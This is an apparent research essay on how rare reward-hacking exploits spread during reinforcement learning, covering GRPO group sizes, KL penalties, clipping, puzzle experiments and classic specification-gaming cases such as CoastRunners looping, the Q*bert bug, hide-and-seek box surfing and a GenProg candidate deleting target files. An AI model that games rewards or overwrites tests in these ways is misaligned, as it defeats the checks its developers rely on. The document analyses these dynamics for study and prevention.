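In the two-outcome model, an exploit may spread slowly, but it can't become rarer. If only the exploit earns reward, the rollouts in a group without it all get the same score, so the group doesn't change the policy. An exploit becomes rarer when other behavior also earns reward.

With a third outcome added to the softmax, a rollout is an honest success with probability h, a failure with probability f, or the exploit with a tiny probability e. When a group contains honest successes and failures but no exploit, the update raises the logit of honest success, lowers the logit of failure by the same amount, and leaves the exploit's logit unchanged. As a result, e stays proportional to √(h × f).

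As honest success rises from 10% to 50%, the exploit becomes about 1.7 times more common even if it is never sampled, because it gains some of the probability that failures lose. As honest success rises further to 99%, the exploit falls to a fifth of its peak, or a third of its starting probability. Rewards for the exploit raise its probability, but this effect is proportional to e, and at 1 in 100,000 it is far too small to offset the decline. On a problem that the model can't solve honestly, h stays near zero, so honest solutions don't displace the exploit. A rare exploit should therefore have the best chance of spreading on impossible or broken tasks.

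The model gives the exploit its own logit, but behaviours in a neural network share parameters, so progress on one task can set back another. Schaul and colleagues show this with two situations that share a single parameter. From many starting points, learning the first temporarily makes the policy worse at the second, which starts to improve only after a long plateau.

If the exploit and the honest solution earn the same reward, Rad and colleagues' equations predict that whichever starts out more common eventually gets all the probability. An exploit that earns more than the honest solution can eventually become the most common, but this may take a long time. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) uses an example from *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), in which three actions earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The policy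 starts by choosing them 1%, 5% and 94% of the time. Under the plain gradient, each action's logit changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage. As long as the worst action keeps the average reward low, the 0.9 action has a positive advantage and a much higher probability than the best action, so its logit grows faster and the policy comes to choose it most of the time. The policy then needs more than 7,000 iterations to move away from that action.

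*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) finds two stages of training in a toy simulation. Training first strengthens a common action with a lower reward, and a rarer action with a higher reward can gain later, once the common one has stopped improving. If the rarer action is an exploit and the common one is an honest solution that misses a few points, a short run may favor the honest solution and a longer run the exploit.

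Mei and Osband propose a remedy that gives extra weight to actions that are both surprising and better than average. In simple settings, it reduces the escape time to roughly the logarithm of how outnumbered the best action was at first. They designed it to help good actions, but it would presumably help a rare exploit just as much.

Chance also affects whether an exploit becomes common. Rad and colleagues compare the randomness of finite groups to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population. Unlike a gene that has died out, a "lost" exploit keeps a tiny probability, and more training can sometimes bring a rare behaviour back. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues continued 30 runs that had failed to learn the rare switch, 21 learned it.

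The effect of an imperfect checker depends on which wrong answers it passes, as well as how many. If it passes 1 wrong answer in 100,000 at random, the policy has nothing to learn from the error. If that one answer passes because it overwrites the tests, the policy can learn to produce more like it, although the checker's average error rate is the same. Rad and colleagues find that an imperfect checker only slows learning, as long as it passes correct answers more often than wrong ones, but their model treats all wrong answers as equally likely to pass.

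### KL penalties, clipping and Adam

A KL penalty to a fixed reference does little to slow an exploit while it is still rare. In the two-outcome model under the plain gradient, the penalty multiplies the push on the exploit's log-odds by 1 − β(z − z0), where z is the current log-odds and z0 is the starting value. The penalty has no effect at the start, when z equals z0. With β = 0.04, which Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues cite as a common value, it would delay takeoff by only about 4%, because the exploit stays close to its starting rate for most of that time.

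The penalty matters more for how common the exploit eventually becomes. With undivided rewards of 0 and 1, the best policy under the penalty raises the exploit's log-odds by 1/β over the reference policy. An exploit that starts at 1 in 100,000 needs an increase of 11.5 to reach one half, so the penalty keeps it below half only if β is above about 0.087. At β = 0.04 the increase is 25, more than enough for the exploit to take over. When the algorithm divides advantages by their standard deviation, the increase in Mroueh's recursion is always at least about 2/β, so the penalty is even weaker.

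Clipping applies when the optimizer takes several steps on the same batch. For a token with a positive advantage, the objective stops rewarding further increases once its probability has grown by a set fraction, often 20%. A token at 50% can rise to 60%, while one at 0.001% can rise only to 0.0012%. If an exploit depended on a single token at 0.001%, that token would need about 60 rounds of sampling to reach 50%, even if every round contained a success. An exploit that depends on several unlikely tokens can grow faster, since each token has its own limit. While successes are rare, however, their scarcity usually limits growth more than clipping does. Li and colleagues point out that neither clipping nor a KL penalty can add successes to a group or make a single success less noisy.

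Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by an estimate of that gradient's typical size. If the exploit supplied most of a parameter's gradient and always pushed the parameter in the same direction, Adam would take steps of nearly constant size, and takeoff would follow the log(1/p0) rule. But while the exploit is rare, nearly all of the gradient comes from other rollouts, so they determine what Adam divides by. The log rule is therefore more plausible late in a takeoff than early.

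Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues measured some of these effects. Runs that used plain gradient descent instead of Adam needed two to three times as many groups with a rewarded success. Lowering the learning rate had an effect of similar size, so step size may explain part of the difference between the optimizers. A KL penalty with β = 1, 25 times the common value, increased the number of groups needed by a factor of about one and a half. Removing gradient clipping, which limits the size of the whole update and is separate from the clipping of token probabilities, made no detectable difference.

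## Dividing rollouts among prompts, groups and updates

A developer can double the rollout volume C by sampling twice as many rollouts per prompt, putting twice as many prompts in each update, or running twice as many updates. The additional prompts can be new or repeated. All three options add the same number of rollouts, but each can affect a rare exploit differently.

As long as an exploit is very rare on every prompt, the way a run divides its rollouts has almost no effect on how often the exploit succeeds. If each rollout has a probability p of success, a group of n rollouts contains a success with a probability of about n × p, as Li and colleagues note. A run of C rollouts has C/n groups, so the expected number of groups with a success is about C × p, whatever the group size. For an exploit that appears in 1 in 100,000 rollouts, a run of 102,400 rollouts would contain about 1.02 such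 groups, whether each group has 4 rollouts or 256.

The division does affect how far those successes move the policy. In the two-outcome model with plain gradient steps, doubling the number of updates doubles the total push toward a rare exploit. Each update averages over its groups, so doubling the prompts per update makes the push less noisy but no larger. Doubling the group size makes the push about 1.4 times as large if the algorithm divides advantages by their spread, and hardly changes it otherwise.

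But developers often raise the learning rate when they enlarge the batch. Cheng et al. and Liu et al. both scale it with the square root of the batch size. With that rule and divided advantages, doubling the group size helps a rare exploit as much as doubling the number of updates.

### Counting successful groups

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested the effect of how rollouts are divided with their tool-switching puzzles, which are simple enough to calculate the right choice at every step. Each puzzle has an obstacle, such as a locked chest, and two tools. In 95% of puzzles, the usual tool, a key, works 80% of the time. In the other 5%, the key never works and the other tool, perhaps a hammer, does. A failed key produces the same message in both cases, so the player has to judge from repeated failures. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the key never works rises from 5% to 21% after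 one failure and 57% after two. With one attempt left, switching is more likely to work once this probability passes 44%, so an ideal player tries the key twice and then uses the hammer.

The researchers created all the pretraining data, 9 million games for each model, so they could control how often it showed a timely switch, from once in 23 decisions after two failures to once in 23,000. Most of the models had 10.7 million parameters. The reinforcement learning used GRPO without a KL penalty and without dividing advantages by their spread, and normally ran for 102,400 rollouts.

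The paper counts a run as taking off if the probability of switching rose by more than five percentage points on more than half of nine test rules, each of which pairs an obstacle with its usual tool. This threshold is much lower than the one for onset, which requires the behaviour in half of all rollouts, but few runs were near it. Of 210 runs, 138 learned the switch for none of the rules, 53 for all nine and 19 for some. One run never tried the switch on one of the rules during training, yet the probability of switching on that rule still rose by 93 percentage points. Training had apparently reinforced a general habit of trying the other tool after a failure.

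With the switch at its most common, 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of 4, and 9 of 10 with groups of 16. With groups of 64 it was 3 of 10, and with groups of 256 it was 1 of 10. All these runs had the same number of rollouts, and the runs with groups of 256 sampled the winning switch about as often as those with groups of 4. The number of successes therefore can't explain the difference. The paper's alternative is the expected number of successful groups, G:

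G = Σ r × [1 − (1 − q_i)^n]

Here q_i is the chance that one rollout on prompt i makes the switch and wins, n is the group size, r is the number of times the run uses each prompt, and the sum runs over the distinct prompts. The researchers calculated G from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Some of the probabilities were too small to estimate by counting, so they read the probability of the switch directly from the model at each decision and sampled only the rest of the game. (This would be harder for an exploit in a language model, which could take thousands of different forms.)

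Across 400 runs, G predicted which ones would take off. About 35 expected successful groups gave even odds, 10 gave one chance in ten, and 80 gave nine in ten. The fitted curve is roughly

P(takeoff) ≈ 1 − exp(−(G/45)^1.5)

This formula has the same form as the one for sampling an exploit at least once, 1 − exp(−pN), except for the 45 and the power of 1.5. A run with G = 3 has a 95% chance of containing at least one successful group but less than a 2% chance of taking off. Ten times the volume would raise the chance of a successful group to nearly 100% and the chance of takeoff to about 42%. As long as takeoff is unlikely, doubling the volume nearly triples its probability. If exploits behave like this, a small pilot run that samples an exploit several times without learning it is weak evidence that a run ten times as large won't learn it.

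### A worked example

Suppose a checker has a flaw that the model can exploit on 5% of prompts, and the model does so in 2% of its rollouts on those prompts. The average exploit rate is 1 in 1,000, so a run of 102,400 rollouts would contain about 102 exploits even if the policy never changed. The number of successful groups depends on the group size:

| Group size | Groups in the run | Groups on exploitable prompts | Expected successful groups | Chance of takeoff on the fitted curve |
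|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25,600 | 1,280 | 99 | 96% |
| 16 | 6,400 | 320 | 88 | 93% |
| 64 | 1,600 | 80 | 58 | 76% |
| 256 | 400 | 20 | 20 | 25% |

With groups of 256, only about 20 groups are for an exploitable prompt. Nearly all of these groups contain the exploit, and the average one contains it five times. With groups of 4, the same 102 exploits are spread across 99 groups. The last column uses a curve fitted to puzzles, so it shows only how much the division of rollouts could matter.

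If the exploit had the same average rate but could appear on any prompt, a group size of 4 would give about 102 successful groups and a group size of 256 would give about 90. How rollouts are divided into groups matters when the group size times the exploit rate on the exploitable prompts is around one or more. An exploit with an average rate of 1 in 100,000 could meet that condition if the model used it often on a few prompts and never on the others.

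It isn't clear why additional successes in the same group add so little. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that the group already points towards the switch after one success. But with undivided advantages, which they used, five successes in a group of 256 push the policy nearly five times as hard as one. Perhaps successes on the same prompt share so many incidental features that they teach the model less about switching in general. Adam may also contribute, because it limits the effect of occasional large gradients, but the number of groups with a success remained the best predictor in runs with plain gradient descent.

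### Repeats, restarts and larger budgets

A repeated prompt gives the model a new chance to succeed, so the count includes it as a new group. In runs with groups of 256, using the same 400 puzzles eight times each instead of once raised the number of runs that took off from 1 in 10 to 10 in 10, but it also made the runs eight times as large. A cleaner comparison used groups of 4 and kept the number of groups fixed. When each puzzle appeared 1, 4, 8, 32 or 64 times, the number of runs that took off was 6, 6, 8, 10 and 10 out of 10, respectively, although the count predicted about 6 each time.

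Repetition probably helps because the model improves on the puzzles it practises. After 100 updates, the chance of a winning switch had grown sixfold on puzzles the run had used eight times, compared with about 2.5-fold on puzzles it had not used. The count uses only the starting probabilities, so it is too low for runs that repeat prompts. Similarly, a model that finds an exploit on one prompt might be more likely to use it again each time that prompt is repeated.

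Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also compared more prompts per update with more updates. One set of runs used 1,600 puzzles, and another spread the same number over four times as many updates. Six of 10 runs took off in each set. The runs with more updates should have had an advantage according to the plain-gradient calculation, but 10 runs per set is too few to rule out a moderate difference.

Restarting made takeoff less likely. The researchers divided a fixed budget into one, two, four or eight runs, each starting from the original model. At least one run took off in 9 out of 10 cases with one run, 7 with two, 5 with four and 3 with eight. A restart discards any progress the switch had made, including progress too small to notice. By the same reasoning, ten small experiments would be less likely to produce a takeoff than one run with their combined volume. Returning to an early checkpoint,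 as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, should also undo some of an exploit's unnoticed growth if the checkpoint is early enough.

On the original budget, no run learned the switch that appeared in 1 in 232 pretraining decisions. With four or eight times as many rollouts, 15 of 20 runs took off, close to the predicted 15.1. For a switch ten times rarer, the researchers calculate that half the runs would take off at about 40 times the original budget, or roughly 4 million rollouts, which is fewer than DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run used. Prime Intellect similarly found that rarer hidden keywords in its stories took longer to spread, but it found no rate low enough to be safe.

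### How far the count carries over

The number of successful groups predicted takeoff better than the number of successful rollouts or distinct prompts under every training recipe that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tried. They varied the original recipe in twelve ways, including the optimizer, learning rate and model size, and repeated seven of their tests under each. Including the original recipe, this made 910 runs. The smallest margin across the thirteen recipes was 12 points of log-likelihood, which means that the observed results were at least 160,000 times as probable under the group count.

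The threshold of 35 is less reliable, since some changes to the recipe doubled or tripled it. When the researchers left out one setting and predicted it from the others, the prediction failed for lower learning rates and for new model sizes, although size had no detectable effect on the threshold between 1.3 million and 85 million parameters. Language models in use are often thousands of times larger, so these results give no reason to expect 35 to apply to them.

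The rare action in these experiments was also a legitimate, correct move, and every successful switch reinforced the same habit. A fake test function that works on any programming problem might spread in a similar way. Unrelated shortcuts that each work on only one task would have less in common, so their successful groups probably shouldn't be added together.

The switch could earn reward only in the changed puzzles, where the usual tool never worked, so it also didn't have to compete with other rewarded rollouts in those groups. Many exploits lack this advantage because they occur on problems that the model can also solve honestly, so they compete with honest solutions in the same group.

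Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group changes the policy without containing a particular rare kind of rewarded rollout. Let μ be the total share of rewarded rollouts and τ the share that belongs to the rare kind. For a group of n rollouts, the probability is

(1 − τ)^n − (μ − τ)^n − (1 − μ)^n

The first term is the chance that the group misses the rare kind. The other two remove groups in which every rollout has the same reward.

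If honest solutions make up 50% of rollouts and an exploit makes up 1%, the probability that a group updates the policy without containing the exploit is 49% with groups of 2, 92% with groups of 8, 53% with groups of 64 and 8% with groups of 256. Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include the exploit. Groups in between tend to reinforce only the honest solution. If the exploit's rate were 1 in 100,000, even groups of 512 would not contain it more than 99% of the time.

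Plyusov and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems. The share of problems it could solve at least once in 256 attempts, which depends partly on rare solutions, was 75% after training with groups of 2, 64% with groups of 8, and 70% with groups of 32. First-attempt accuracy rose steadily from 36% to 39% as group size increased. These results concern correct answers, but the formula applies to anything that earns reward.

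A larger group can therefore help or hinder the learning of an exploit. On a fixed budget, it can reduce the number of successful groups, as in the puzzle runs, but also the number of updates that strengthen honest solutions while missing the exploit.

### Very large groups

Some developers use large groups to find solutions that a model rarely produces. Liu and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 training steps and raised the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to 512. They call the approach BroRL, for broad reinforcement learning.

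Their argument follows how one update redistributes probability between correct and incorrect outcomes, much as an engineer would track mass moving between two tanks. Up to a positive factor, the change in the total probability of correct outcomes is

(R_c − S) × Q_neg × A + (S − R_w) × Q_pos × B + S × (Q_pos × U_neg − Q_neg × U_pos)

R_c and R_w are the rewards for correct and incorrect outcomes, and Q_pos and Q_neg are the total probabilities of each. A is the sum of the squared probabilities of the correct outcomes in the group's sample, and B is the same sum for the incorrect ones. U_pos and U_neg are the corresponding sums for correct and incorrect outcomes outside the sample. S is the sum of the rewards of the distinct sampled outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

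The first two terms can't be negative, because the update raises sampled correct outcomes and lowers sampled incorrect ones. The third term can be negative, because if S is positive, the update lowers the outcomes that the group missed, including correct ones. An outcome with probability p contributes p² × (1 − p)^n to the unsampled sums on average, so the third term shrinks as the group grows.

Liu and colleagues also simulated a policy that chooses among 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct. With small groups, some correct tokens became less probable even as the total probability of correct tokens rose. With very large groups, every correct token became more probable.

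In this analysis "correct" means only that the outcome earned reward, so a group large enough to protect every rare correct answer would also protect a rare exploit. When most of the sampled probability on a prompt belongs to failures, S is negative and the update raises the probability of outcomes that the group missed. This is another reason to expect rare exploits to survive better on very hard tasks.

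Even a group of 512 rollouts is unlikely to contain the rarest exploits. If an exploit appears in 1 in 100,000 rollouts, increasing the group size from 16 to 512 raises the chance that a group contains it from 0.016% to 0.5%. The largest simulated groups had 51,200 samples.

The gains on the language model were modest. After about 11 million samples, runs with groups of 512 scored 62.6 on mathematics, 53.3 on code and 62.7 on reasoning tasks. Runs with groups of 16 scored 62.0, 52.7 and 61.5 after about 10 million samples. The runs with larger groups also used 128 prompts per update instead of 512 and had about a fifth as many updates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of group size. Liu and colleagues tested no group sizes between 16 and 512 on the language model.

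Larger groups also made the hardware more efficient, nearly doubling the number of samples generated per second. This speedup could affect exploit discovery more than group size itself does, because a developer with a fixed number of GPU-hours could generate almost twice as many rollouts.

### The best group size for a given budget

Cheng and colleagues measured how the best group size changes with the budget. They tested groups of 8 to 2,048 rollouts with three language models on mathematics problems, using about 120,000 GPU-hours. For each volume C, they looked for the group size that gave the highest reward on problems outside the training set.

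The best group size grew with C and then levelled off. On easier problems, which the main model solved in 30% to 60% of attempts before training, the best size reached 512, and groups of 2,048 did no better. On harder problems, which the model solved in at most one attempt in 16, it levelled off earlier. Very large groups used many of their rollouts on problems the model still couldn't solve, whereas smaller groups allowed more updates on problems where it was making progress.

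Large groups helped in different ways on the two sets. On the easier problems, they mainly made the model more consistent, which Cheng and colleagues measured by the share of problems it solved in all four attempts. On the harder problems, they mainly increased the share it solved at least once in four attempts, because larger groups included rare successes. On problems that the original model had failed in all 128 attempts, larger groups kept increasing the share solved at least once, even when they lowered average reward.

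The number of prompts per update mattered less than the group size. Varying the number of prompts changed the reward by 1.9% on the easier problems and 2.2% on the harder ones, while varying the group size changed it by 9.2% and 3.1%, respectively. Larger groups also produced more even progress across problems. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to interference, in which an update that helps with one problem makes the model worse at another.

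These results don't necessarily conflict with the puzzle experiments, where small groups did better. The puzzle runs used only 102,400 rollouts, enough for six updates with 32 prompts per update and groups of 512. Cheng and colleagues also favour small groups when the budget is small, as does *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025). The two experiments also measured different things, and a policy can gain average reward without learning any particular rare behaviour.

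Other studies differ on how much the budget matters. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a best group size that doesn't depend on the budget. In its experiments, the best size was usually 32 on one set of mathematics problems and 64 on another, but it rose to 128 on the second set with larger budgets. *SALT* (2026) compared groups of 2 to 256 on a fixed rollout budget and found diminishing returns with ordinary GRPO, which it attributes to gradients from different rollouts cancelling out.

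### Searching for solutions also finds exploits

Choices that help a model find rare solutions should also help it find rare exploits, because the algorithm receives the same reward for both. This is an inference from how the algorithms work, since neither Liu and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues measured exploits.

Larger groups may contribute mostly by making larger runs worthwhile. Cheng and colleagues found that with small groups, reward rose quickly and then stopped improving, which gives a developer a reason to end the run. With larger groups, reward kept improving over a wider range of budgets. A developer who acts on these findings ends up with a larger C, which matters more than group size for a very rare exploit. Deng and colleagues found that more rollouts per prompt can make hacking start earlier, but they kept the number of prompts per update the same, so the total volume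 rose too.

A developer can also divide the rollouts unevenly among prompts. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that gives more rollouts to hard prompts and fewer to easy ones while keeping the average fixed. Suppose an exploit works only on the hardest 10% of prompts. Giving those prompts 16 rollouts each instead of 4, and cutting the rest to about 2.7 each, leaves C unchanged but produces four times as many rollouts that could contain the exploit.

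Some methods generate many rollouts and train on only a few of them, which strengthens selection as well as discovery. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) generated between 4 and 16 rollouts per prompt and used a learned model that scored the reasoning to help select four for each update. As the number of candidates grew, test accuracy rose and then fell, and the paper links the decline to reward hacking. A flaw in the scoring model has more influence when the model helps select four rollouts from 16 than when only four are generated, even if the policy never discovers a new exploit.

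## How agents trained from scratch find exploits

An agent trained from scratch begins with random parameters, so its first attempts are close to random. Unlike a language model, it has no pretraining to make some exploits more likely than others. Rogero writes that simple algorithms found high-scoring behaviour more or less by accident, but an agent is very unlikely to find a long exploit that way. If an exploit takes k exact actions in a row, and the agent chooses uniformly at random among A actions at each step, one attempt succeeds with probability A^(−k).

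An agent that picks among four actions at random has a 4^(−10) chance, or 1 in 1,048,576, of producing a specific sequence of ten actions. With the 18 actions that some Atari games allow, the chance is about 1 in 3.6 trillion. A long episode improves the odds if the sequence can start anywhere. With four actions and 1,000 starting points, the chance rises to about 1 in 1,000 per episode. But many exploits work only from one place, which the agent first has to reach. *First return, then explore* (2020) notes that many environments contain states that random actions can't easily reach even in hundreds of billions of frames.

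Agents still find long exploits, usually because something breaks the sequence into shorter pieces. Suppose the agent earns a reward after the first five actions and learns to repeat them. It then needs 4^5 = 1,024 tries on average for each half, or 2,048 in total. With m equal pieces, the expected number of tries is m × A^(k/m).

| Progress the agent can keep (k = 10, A = 4) | Expected tries |
|---|---|
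| None until all ten actions are right | 1,048,576 |
| After every five actions | 2,048 |
| After every two actions | 80 |
| After every action | 40 |

These figures leave out the training that the agent needs to repeat each piece reliably, which may take much longer than finding it.

### Where new behaviour comes from

The simplest way for an agent to find an exploit is by taking random actions. Under ε-greedy exploration, the agent usually takes the action it currently rates best, but takes a random one with a small probability ε. It is therefore more likely to find exploits that are close to its usual behaviour. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, each specific departure from that behaviour has a probability of 2.5%. An exploit that needs three specific departures turns up in about 1 in 64,000 tries, and one that needs ten in about 1 in 10^16.

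The way an agent randomizes its actions also affects which sequences it is likely to try. In *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019), the agent repeated its previous action 95% of the time while exploring. If it otherwise picks one of four buttons at random, it has about an 18% chance of holding a particular button for ten steps, but only about a 2 in 10^18 chance of producing a particular ten-step sequence that changes button at every step. If all four buttons were equally likely at every step, each sequence would have about a one-in-a-million chance.

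An entropy bonus is an extra term in the training objective that rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several actions. In a one-step problem, the policy that maximizes reward plus c times entropy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(reward/c). *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) used a c of 0.01. At that value, an action whose reward is 0.05 below the best action's is about 150 times less likely to be chosen, and one whose reward is 0.1 below is about 22,000 times less likely. The real ratios depend on how the algorithm scales its rewards. So the bonus does little to help an agent find an exploit that starts with a low-reward action.

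Novelty bonuses reward the agent for reaching states it has rarely seen. One version that Baker and colleagues tested adds a reward of 0.1/√N for a state visited N times. Novelty bonuses can help a lot in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that requires hundreds of precise actions between rewards. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), an agent with a novelty bonus had seen 15 rooms after 50 million frames, while one without it had seen two and so could not have found an exploit in any of the others.

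A novelty bonus helps only with states that the designer's measure counts as new. Baker and colleagues' agent moved boxes a great deal when they counted only the boxes' positions, but much less when they also counted rotation and velocity. The bonus is also itself a reward, and it has its own flaws. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) point out in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* that a common measure of novelty can stay high for observations that are merely random.

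Evolutionary methods instead make random mutations to a candidate's parameters, program code or body, then run the mutant for a whole episode. One mutation can change hundreds of actions in a coordinated way, for example by making the candidate lean slightly to the left at every step, so A^(−k) is the wrong estimate here.

### Small rewards that lead to an exploit

In the racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course, not by progressing around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that found an isolated lagoon with three targets. It circled there, timing its turns to hit the targets just as they reappeared. The agent's boat kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, and it never finished the race, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

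The agent could learn that loop in stages because every target it hit earned points. Presumably it hit one target, learned to turn towards the next, and improved its timing from there. It would have had almost no chance of finding the exact sequence of steering commands at random. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) mentions earlier reports of agents looping for small repeated rewards in three Atari games.

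Evolution can also reach an exploit in small steps. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for their average ground speed over ten seconds. Sims hoped they would walk or crawl, but they became tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further. A slightly taller body probably falls slightly faster, so selection would have favoured each step towards the exploit.

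Some exploits take very little search to find. In another case from the same collection, Robert Feldt tried in 1997 to evolve a controller that brakes aircraft landing on a carrier. Solutions with near-perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied forces so large that the number overflowed, so the simulator recorded a force of zero and gave them a perfect score for gentle braking.

### The Q*bert bug

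*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) found a bug in the Atari game Q*bert that, as far as anyone can tell, had no such trail of small rewards. The paper used an evolution strategy, which adds random noise to a network's parameters to make 798 variants, lets each variant play one episode, and moves the parameters towards the best 50. A thousand rounds would use about 800,000 episodes.

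One of the resulting policies finished the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game didn't advance, the platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million. The researchers didn't know why. The policy couldn't trigger the bug reliably, and it scored low in 22 of 30 evaluation games.

The paper doesn't state how many runs found the bug, but its scores suggest that one of the three runs with the main settings did. That run averaged 263,242 points, which is consistent with eight scores near a million and 22 low ones. The other two averaged 16,673 and 5,137. One success in three is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 91%, so it is very weak evidence of how easy the bug is to find.

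Training time may have mattered. The best of the three runs with about a fifth of the training time scored 8,000, far too low to have come from the bug. But three runs are too few to separate the effect of training time from luck.

### Box surfing after 380 million episodes

Baker and colleagues trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, ramps and movable boxes. The hiders get +1 at each step if all of them are out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers get the opposite. Agents get no reward for touching any object.

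After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began building forts out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers began using ramps to climb in. About 10 million episodes later, the hiders started dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. In the paper's tests of scale, the default model took 132 million episodes to reach this stage. The researchers thought no further strategies would emerge.

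After 380 million total episodes, the seekers found a way around the locked ramps. They brought a box to a ramp, climbed the ramp onto the box, and rode the box to the fort. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes too.

Box surfing exploits the simulated physics more than the reward, since the seekers do find the hiders. Hiders that ran out of the play area came closer to cheating the reward, and the researchers set a 10-point penalty for going too far.

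The flaw behind box surfing existed from the first episode. While the ramps were unlocked, seekers had an easier way to reach the hiders, so surfing would have earned them little extra. They also had to learn to use ramps before they could board a box from one. An exploit can therefore go unused for hundreds of millions of episodes and become worthwhile only after other behaviour has changed. The formula for the probability of sampling an exploit at least once doesn't account for this because it assumes a fixed rate.

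The 380 million episodes are about 70 times DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rollout volume, although each one takes far less compute than a long piece of reasoning by a language model. Volume alone wasn't enough. Runs with the two smallest batch sizes never learned to lock the ramps. When the researchers removed the interior walls, the agents went through only four stages of strategy, or two if the researchers also fixed the team sizes.

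### What the algorithm does with one lucky find

If an agent stumbles on an exploit once in a million episodes, its chance of repeating it soon depends heavily on what the algorithm does with that episode.

On-policy methods discard the episode containing the exploit after using it for the current update. In Baker and colleagues' setup, a 160-step stretch of play made up 16 of the 320,000 pieces in the training buffer, or one part in 20,000. Each piece was used in at most four optimization steps. If those steps don't make the exploit noticeably more likely, the agent has to find it by chance again. The success does still affect PPO's critic, raising its value estimates for the states that led to the exploit. Later actions that reach those states can then get a positive advantage even if the exploit fails.

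Algorithms that learn the value of each action, such as deep Q-learning, usually store past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. An agent that trains on 32 stored steps after every four new ones uses each step eight times on average. Some versions replay surprising steps more often.

These algorithms also bootstrap, meaning they estimate an action's value from the reward it earned plus the estimated value of the next state. After the agent finds an exploit by chance, the estimated value of the exploit's last action rises first, then that of the action before it, and so on back to the start. These estimates can keep rising even if the agent never repeats the exploit, as long as the stored steps remain in the buffer. Once each action in the sequence is rated above its alternatives, an agent that mostly picks the highest-rated action will switch to the exploit.

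With replay, a behaviour's rarity therefore slows its spread less than it does with the plain policy gradient. Replay doesn't help the agent find the behaviour in the first place, though, and using an experience eight times may not be enough to change a large network much. Ecoffet and colleagues add that a buffer would have to be very large to keep data about parts of the environment the agent no longer visits, and that large buffers make training less stable.

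Evolutionary algorithms keep a lucky candidate if its score ranks high enough. In the Q*bert experiments, the best of the 798 variants got about 8% of the weight in the next update, however large its lead. Finding an exploit once therefore shifts the policy towards it, but the updated policy may not reproduce it. Other evolutionary algorithms copy successful candidates more directly.

Selection can also reward the wrong candidate. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. In one experiment, it scored candidates by comparing their output with target files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others, so selection based on those scores could not favor the one that had deleted the files. GRPO would have the same problem, since it gets no learning signal from a group whose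 scores are all equal.

Go-Explore deliberately returns to promising states it has found. It shrinks each screen to a coarse picture of 11 by 8 pixels and keeps an archive of the pictures it has seen, each with the route that led there. Then it picks one, restores the game to that point and takes up to 100 random actions. If it reaches a known picture with a higher score, it replaces the stored route. In terms of the table of expected tries, the archive lets the agent keep its progress even when it has earned no reward, as long as the screen looks different enough to count as a new picture.

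This search found a little-known bug in Montezuma's Revenge. After a certain sequence of actions, the player can stay indefinitely in the treasure room at the end of a level, where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. Ecoffet and colleagues ran the search 100 times, for 1.2 billion frames each. It solved the first level in 57 runs, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring route used the bug. Reaching the treasure room seems to have been the hard part, since at least 89% of the runs that solved the level also found the bug.

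To turn a route in the archive into a policy, the researchers started an agent near the end of the route, trained it with PPO until it matched the route's score, and moved the starting point back bit by bit. This worked in 40% of attempts with one route that solved the first level, and in all five attempts with ten routes. They left out the routes that used the bug, but the same method could presumably train an agent to reliably repeat an exploit that was found only once by chance.

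### Abrupt changes in more capable agents

Pan and colleagues studied what happens to flawed rewards as agents become more capable. They built nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID-19, managing blood glucose and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and measured the true reward separately. They mostly varied the size of the network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task.

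For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those cases it fell abruptly at some size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In one traffic task, the goal was to keep commutes short, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the others a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so highway traffic kept moving but the stopped car never finished its commute.

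These thresholds are parameter counts, so they don't show how many rollouts it takes to find an exploit. Each point on the curve is a separately trained agent. A larger network may have sampled an exploit that a smaller one didn't, or both may have sampled it and only the larger one learned it.

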